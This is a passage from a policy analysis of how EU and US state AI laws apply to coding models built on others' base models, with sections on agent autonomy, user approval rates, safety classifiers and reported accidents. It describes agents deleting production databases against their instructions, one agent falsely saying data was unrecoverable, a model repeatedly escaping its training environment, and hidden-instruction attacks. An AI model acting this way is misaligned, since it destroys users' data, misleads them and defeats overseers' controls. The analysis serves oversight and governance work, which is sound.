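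If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the test with a third of a fixed threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose base model. On a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K2.5, a company would reach the lower figure after training on about 174 billion tokens. If it knew that Moonshot had used 30 trillion tokens, it could train on 10 trillion before reaching a third of the original compute. A fairly small modifier could therefore become a provider because the base model's developer didn't disclose its compute.

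Cognition's position is less clear. It described SWE-1.5's training as relatively small, so that model may well have stayed under the one-third threshold. SWE-2 is a harder case because its base, Kimi K3, is much larger than K2.5. If K3 has systemic risk and Cognition used more than a third of K3's training compute, Cognition would take on the systemic-risk duties as well. If it used less, it wouldn't become a provider. Determining which applies would require knowing K3's training compute and how much compute Cognition used.

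### Whether a coding model is general-purpose

Cursor could argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates text, including code, and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. But the Commission makes an exception for models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather.

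The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls Composer 2 "a specialized model", which supports this argument, and Cursor's co-founder joked that it couldn't help with taxes. But Composer started from Kimi, a general-purpose model, and Cursor's own list of its uses includes answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs. Programming also covers many kinds of work, from repairing an invoice export to analysing biological data. I expect the exception would be hard to win without tests showing that Composer had lost most of Kimi's other abilities.

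The argument is stronger under the state laws, because they count a model as a foundation model only if it is "designed for generality of output". Cursor designed Composer for software engineering. A company could in principle train a pure coding model with far more than 10^26 operations and still claim that it had not trained a foundation model. No court appears to have ruled on that claim.

### What the EU could require

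If Cursor is only a modifier, its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only its own changes, not how Moonshot trained Kimi. Cursor would also need a representative in the EU.

The systemic-risk duties are much heavier. By the estimate above, Kimi K2.5 is below 10^25 FLOP, so Cursor wouldn't take on these duties just by using Kimi. But the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters a company starts from, which puts Composer 2 above the threshold. Cursor's own training compute is also above it, even without Kimi's. The guidelines don't discuss a modifier that takes a smaller model above the threshold, and the FAQ emphasises how limited a modifier's duties are. Cursor could rely on that emphasis, but the 10^25 presumption covers any general-purpose model, whoever trained its base.

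Cursor could also try to rebut the presumption. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and show that Composer's abilities don't match those of the most advanced models. Benchmark scores would count as evidence, but promising good safeguards wouldn't, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk. Cursor's description of Composer 2 as "a frontier-level coding model" could weaken its case. The duties would apply while the Commission decided.

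Offering Composer only inside the editor doesn't exempt its provider from these duties, because a model is on the EU market once its provider sells a product there that contains it, even without a public API. The Commission treats a model as the same model when its provider trains it further, so updating it every five hours doesn't create a new model each time. The provider does have to keep the documentation and risk assessment up to date.

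The Act exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties. Composer can't qualify because its parameters are private. Kimi K2.5 might qualify, since the Commission allows licences to require attribution and the main condition in Moonshot's licence is a label. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because some businesses need a separate agreement to use it commercially. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

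The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $60 million. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins reports the same amounts for Illinois.

An incident would test these duties sooner than a dispute over paperwork would. The Commission's AI Office treats as reportable any serious cybersecurity breach related to a systemic-risk model or its infrastructure. The theft of Cursor's session traces in autumn 2026 might qualify, because the attacker went on to enter internal tools. Whether it does would depend on how closely the affected systems were connected to Composer.

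### Why the state laws miss Composer

The state laws impose no duties on a company, whatever its revenue, unless it has trained a frontier model, which is one above the compute threshold. Cursor had annualised revenue of more than $2 billion in March 2026, so it could pass the $500 million mark in three months, but that would matter only if it had trained a frontier model. A startup with almost no revenue that trained one would have to publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents.

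California's legislature chose this to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

The laws are unclear about models that two companies trained in turn. The compute total includes the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model appears to be a frontier model. But in California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The second company used far less than that itself, so it may not be a frontier developer.

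If the base counts towards the second company's total, that company is a frontier developer. If it doesn't, neither company is, and nobody has to publish anything about the model. The first reading avoids that result, but it could also make anyone who materially changed a base already above 10^26 a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning. Illinois's wording omits the phrase about what the person has used, which makes the first reading slightly easier to support there. The choice of reading doesn't affect Composer, because the combined total is too small.

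New York's governor wrote in her approval memo for the original act that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company may explain the limits of what it knows (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This suggests that she expected the original developer to report some incidents involving modified versions. Such reporting wouldn't cover Composer, because Kimi K2.5 is itself far below the threshold.

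Even for frontier models, the states require reports only of very serious incidents. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack could qualify, but an agent deleting one customer's database almost certainly wouldn't. SWE-2.1's escapes from its training environment probably wouldn't either, even if SWE-2.1 were a frontier model, because nobody was hurt and developers must report an agent's evasion of their controls only if it involves deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

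### How training from scratch changes the position

The larger model that Cursor announced with SpaceXAI in May 2026, with ten times as much total compute, would very likely exceed the states' threshold of 10^26. Ten times my estimate of total compute is 2.3 × 10^26 for Composer 2 and 3.8 × 10^26 for Composer 2.5. The new model would stay below the threshold only if my estimates were more than double the true values.

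Training from scratch also removes the question of whether another company's pretraining counts. A company that intends to use enough compute becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training. In the EU, the provider would have to document the whole model, not just its changes to an existing one.

It is harder to tell which company has the duties. SpaceXAI sells the Grok models under its own name, so it is probably the provider under EU law of any it offers in the EU. The state laws assign duties based on who trained the model. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting together, which could cover a joint project. If it does, Cursor might have duties for a Grok model even though SpaceXAI sells it.

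Composer did not become a frontier model when SpaceX bought Cursor, because the states apply the compute test to each model separately, even though they add affiliates' revenue together. SpaceX has to apply its safety framework to its frontier models, but it could legally leave out Composer 2.5, which runs in the same editor as Grok. Extending the framework to Composer would be simple, since SpaceXAI already runs this kind of safety test on Grok.

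New York's filing rules will matter if a company like Cursor changes hands again. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the filed information changes materially. A new parent company would probably count as a material change, because the statement lists the main owners. The state would learn who controls the model, but not whether the new owner may train on old user sessions.

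### Mandatory summaries of training data

The EU's training-data summary could settle some of the questions that Cursor and Cognition have left open. In the Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers state whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it, such as their prompts. They separately state whether they used data from people's interactions with their other products or services. If they did, they have to describe those products in general terms.

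Cursor would have to answer yes to the first question for Composer because it has documented training on users' responses. The second question would cover sessions from elsewhere in the editor, including those that ran on Claude or GPT. The answer would settle whether sessions on other models entered the training data, but a yes wouldn't show whether Cursor had used the text of those sessions for pretraining or only the users' reactions as rewards.

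The template also has questions about synthetic data and the AI models that produced it. A provider's answers could reveal distillation from a rival, unless the provider counts a Claude patch that a user accepted as user data. Similarly, SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 before SpaceX owned Cursor, so the company could list Cursor's sessions as data from another company and answer no to both questions about its own users.

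Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems. According to a legislative summary reproduced by CalMatters, the requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and also covers substantial modifications to those systems. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so it very likely applies to Composer and the SWE models even though SB 53 doesn't.

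AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of where the training data came from, roughly how much there was and when the developer collected it. The developer must also disclose whether the data includes personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic data. The law has no specific requirement for user sessions, but a company that trained on them would have to include them as a source. Sessions often contain names and email addresses, so it would be hard to claim that the data includes no personal information.

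Companies don't have to state in either summary which privacy settings applied to the data, but both summaries could help customers compare a company's public account with its terms. If a company's terms allow training on sessions but it answers no to both questions about user data in its EU summary, customers have a specific statement they can hold the company to.

The same documents would show whether Cursor and Cognition accept that these laws apply to them. A provider must publish its EU summary, and a developer must post its AB 2013 documentation on its website. New York will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A company that considered itself a modifier below the one-third threshold would have no EU summary to publish, so a missing summary could mean that the company had broken the law or that it had calculated that its compute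 fell below the threshold. Publishing its total compute in FLOP would let outsiders tell which was true.

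## Whether oversight should follow autonomy in use or capability

Most of these laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability, which is what a model can do when testers push it with good tools and no safeguards. Deployment autonomy is what an agent may do without approval, with which permissions, and for how long. Composer 2 appears to fall well below the states' compute threshold, but a developer can give it a terminal and a database password and leave it working unsupervised for hours.

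Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision and needn't rise with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot.

ExxonMobil staff have turned this distinction into a company procedure that rates each agent once for what it can do and again for what the company allows (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Separating Capability from Permission*). They put advanced coding agents at level 4 of 5 for capability but expect most real applications to be allowed level 3 at most. At level 3, a person supervises, and the agent's actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other protection.

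According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high benchmark score suggests that an agent could work alone, but doesn't show whether anyone lets it.

### A strong chatbot and a weak agent

Suppose one company uses a highly capable model only in a chat window. A developer pastes in invoicing code, reads the suggested fix and copies it back. If the model suggests a command that would erase every invoice, nothing is erased unless the developer runs it. A second company uses a weaker agent that runs its own commands with production credentials, the passwords to the systems customers are using. The weaker model makes more mistakes, and they take effect before anyone reads them, so the second company is much more likely to have a serious accident.

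If the user wants to do harm, the chat window may be more dangerous. Someone attacking a hospital's network will copy commands out of it, and a stronger model gives better ones. Requiring the user's approval doesn't help, because the user is the attacker.

Capability also affects how well permissions work, because they restrain only a model that can't get around them. SWE-2.1 found new ways out of its training environment four times, and a weaker model might have found none.

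### Counting the damage that gets through

A simple model of accidents multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × D

N is the number of runs, p is the chance that a run includes a damaging action, c is the share of those actions that somebody or something catches, and D is the average damage from one that gets through. With a million runs a day, a chance of 1 in 100,000 and half caught, five damaging actions a day get through:

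1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 = 5

If each costs $10,000 to repair, the expected harm is $50,000 a day. Halving any of the four quantities would halve the expected harm. Better training can lower p, a harness that blocks bad commands can raise c, and good customer backups can lower D.

The calculation leaves out rare catastrophes if D comes only from ordinary accidents. Suppose one run in a billion also causes $10 billion of damage. That would happen about once every 1,000 days and add $10 million a day to the expected harm, 200 times as much as the ordinary accidents. Yet there would be a 48% chance of no such event in two years, so a company could have an excellent accident record that doesn't reflect most of the expected harm.

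The calculation also treats p as a fixed chance, but thousands of agents can fail on the same day if an attacker hides instructions in a popular software library or a company releases a bad checkpoint.

### How often users approve without looking

The best measurements of c come from Anthropic's Claude Code. Users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when they are paying attention.

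Many users have turned off permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so these users had chosen to change the setting.

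Users may still watch an agent whose actions are approved automatically. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, even though they approve fewer steps by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that people still give models less freedom than the models can handle.

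Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands. The table puts these results into the exposure calculation, where agents attempt ten damaging actions a day:

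| Who or what checks | Share caught | Damaging actions that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 50% | 5 |
| Human testers | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Human testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 9.5 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 1.1 |

Adding the human back would barely help. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the testers and classifier together would have caught 89.6%.

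Anthropic had a product to promote, and its testers, who weren't risking their own code, may have taken less care than people working on their employer's database. Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

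Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about hidden instructions than about accidents.

These figures all describe Claude Code. Cursor doesn't appear to have published a similar test of how well people supervise Composer.

### Accidents and the models behind them

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose service builds software from written requests, deleted a live database. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change code without permission. It is unclear which model powered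 the agent.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. Vanlightly writes on his blog that Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's documentation described the feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

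On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, not Cursor's own model, Composer. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that some rental companies couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

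Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* traces the damage to several ordinary weaknesses. The agent was working in a test environment when its credentials failed. It then used a token (a kind of password for software) that was meant for a limited job but gave broad powers at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation before deleting the data, and the backups were on the same storage volume.

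The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints the agent's later explanation, which lists the rules it broke. The explanation shows that the rules were in its instructions and didn't stop it, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation after the fact.

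Three similar accidents have been reported in less detail. Google's Gemini CLI deleted a user's files in July 2025, according to Vanlightly. A year later, Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and wiped it, and backups restored only part of the data. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to how the agent handled Windows junctions, which make a folder stored in one place appear in another.

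Four of the five accidents therefore involved models from Anthropic or Google, and the model in the fifth is unclear. These accidents don't show whether Composer is safer than Claude, because Claude is very widely used in coding agents and nobody publishes the number of runs needed to calculate accident rates. They do show that an application-layer company needs oversight even when it hasn't trained the model. They also show that being able to undo a mistake matters a lot, since Lemkin lost far less than PocketOS did.

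### The case for compute and capability thresholds

Compute is a practical basis for deciding whom to regulate. For a given type of model, it correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to measure, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. A high compute threshold also exempts small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the industry is low.

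Severe misuse is the best reason to regulate capability itself. Someone who wants to attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus will give an agent every permission it needs. Limits on autonomy can't stop that person, so protection has to come from limiting what the model can or will do, or who can access it. Frontier developers already apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, though *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that their frameworks include little about who may obtain those capabilities.

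Compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and the computing power used while a model runs are growing in importance. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists fine-tuning a smaller model as one way to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold. Application-layer companies do something similar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter.

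Testing capability directly would catch changes that a compute total might miss, such as the jump in cyberattack skill between SWE-2 and SWE-2.1. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties. Lawmakers could avoid this by using a low compute threshold to decide who must run the tests, and the test results to decide who needs stronger safeguards.

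### The case for rules attached to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend heavily on developing advanced AI, for example more than $1 billion a year. They compare this to banking, where products change quickly and a failure in one part of a company can make its other products dangerous. Testing a developer's models wouldn't reveal, for example, that it had let a spy steal a powerful training method or had failed to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems.

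SpaceX almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, so a company rule could cover Cursor's Composer as well as Grok, whereas the state laws let SpaceX leave Composer out.

Cognition is a harder case because it might escape the spending rule despite SWE-2.1's ability to attack software. Its cash burn could reach $800 million in 2026, but not all of that is research. The California report calls generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". A spending rule makes more sense as an addition to capability tests than as a replacement for them.

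### The case for rules on permissions and use

Jeremy Howard argued in 2024 that the creator of a general tool can't ensure that nobody misuses it (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses, such as health care and critical infrastructure, rather than model development.

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, applies a similar argument to agents. He argues that no pre-release test can cover every tool an agent will use, including tools that don't exist yet. He wants continuous checks of real behaviour, with duties that grow with an agent's "impact, autonomy, and exposure". Stoica has a commercial interest in the subject, since he co-founded Databricks and other technology companies. But the PocketOS accident supports his point about context, because the same model with a restricted token couldn't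 have deleted that database.

His comparison with crime is less convincing for catastrophes. Punishing a thief may deter the next one, but punishing someone who engineered an epidemic would not undo the harm. Governments do restrict access to explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone has misused them.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, because that classification depends largely on the area of use. A coding agent that maintains a car-rental database probably isn't high-risk under the Act, even if it can delete all the data.

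Rules on use can also burden a lot of harmless activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill that could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would help decide who saw the advertisement. Similarly, a rule that required human approval before any program deleted production data would apply to a nightly script that removes invoices older than seven years.

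One solution is to regulate systems that choose their own actions but not fixed scripts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that carry out predefined workflows from those that act independently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) would reserve closer scrutiny for systems with riskier capabilities, such as running code or changing an agent's permissions.

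The table shows how simple versions of the three rules would probably apply to four cases:

| Case | Training compute above 10^26 | AI spending above $1 billion a year | Rules on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude deletes a database through Cursor | Could cover Anthropic, but not Cursor | Covers Anthropic, and now Cursor through SpaceX | Covers Cursor's harness |
| Composer 2.5 deletes a database | No | Covers Cursor through SpaceX | Covers Cursor's harness |
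| A criminal uses a startup's small model to attack a company | No | No | The criminal ignores them |
| A spy steals a large developer's training method | Only if the law also covers company security | Yes | No |

None of the three covers the criminal with the small model, so direct tests of capability matter. Rules on permissions most directly address the cause of the accidents in the first two rows.

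### Levels, permission limits, reports and logs

Feng and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's maximum level of autonomy. They define five levels by the user's role, from least to most autonomy for the agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An outside body would test the agent and certify that it stays at or below its level. In the test, a standby user helps only as much as the agent needs to succeed.

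But an approver who agrees to everything isn't much different from an observer. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger, and Anthropic's tests suggest it is common. A certificate would be more informative if it also included the number of planted dangerous commands that the user or the harness had caught.

Permission limits apply whether or not anyone is paying attention. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends the old security principle of least privilege, giving a system only the permissions its task requires. If the token had worked only in PocketOS's test environment, the deletion would have failed with an error message. If the deletion had still gone through, separate backups would have limited the damage.

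Agents often need different permissions as a task changes, so users also need an easy way to withdraw them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, though most of the five commercial agents in the survey did better. None of the systems in the literature had formally verified enforcement, a mathematical proof that the limits always hold.

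Incident reports would help estimate p and D. The legal duties described earlier mostly concern catastrophes, so they would not cover the PocketOS incident. The public AI Incident Database has an entry on Replit, but entries built from press reports can leave out basic facts such as which model was used. A useful report would name the model version and the harness, list the agent's permissions, and state who approved the action and what the customer recovered. Companies would also have to publish their total number of runs, because otherwise the most popular agent would look like the most dangerous. Stoica proposes protecting companies that disclose incidents in good faith, which makes sense because otherwise the company that reports most honestly could suffer most.

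Logs can settle disputes about what happened, but they can also contain private code. The company wouldn't need to keep the whole session, because the harness could record only each command, the permission it used, who or what approved it and the checkpoint that produced it, with any passwords removed. The customer could hold this record and hand it over only after an accident, which would fit better with privacy mode.

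### When the model changes but its permissions don't

Cursor can replace Composer's checkpoint every five hours, and if the new version is more reckless, a customer faces more risk without having changed any permissions. An autonomy certificate would have the same problem. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew it when the model changes, with a faster process for minor updates. But their test measures how much an agent involves its user, and a series of minor updates changed that in Composer, which learned to ask questions instead of making edits.

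Users also build up trust in model versions that have since been replaced. A developer who runs five sessions per working day would take 30 weeks to reach 750 sessions, the point at which Claude Code users approved everything more than 40% of the time. Cursor could deploy about 1,000 checkpoints in that period.

Compute thresholds work poorly for training on user sessions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the training total for a model that keeps learning after release should include all the compute used to run it. Including it could put a popular but weak model over the threshold just because it has many users, but if it is left out, small updates could change the model's behaviour while adding little to the total.

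Training on synthetic tasks can also change an agent's behaviour, but user sessions add the risk that poor supervision becomes part of the training signal. If a company rewarded every command that users approved, and its users approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 86% of those dangerous commands would earn the reward. Cursor hasn't said that it uses command approvals this way, but its reward could have a similar flaw if it counts edits that survive only because nobody read them.

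There is good reason for extra oversight of companies that train on live sessions, however much compute they use. They should have to show that their rewards don't favour dangerous actions that users fail to notice. They could also let customers who give an agent production credentials stay on a fixed checkpoint until they have tested a newer one. Those customers would get improvements later, and the company would still need to be able to withdraw a checkpoint it knew to be dangerous.
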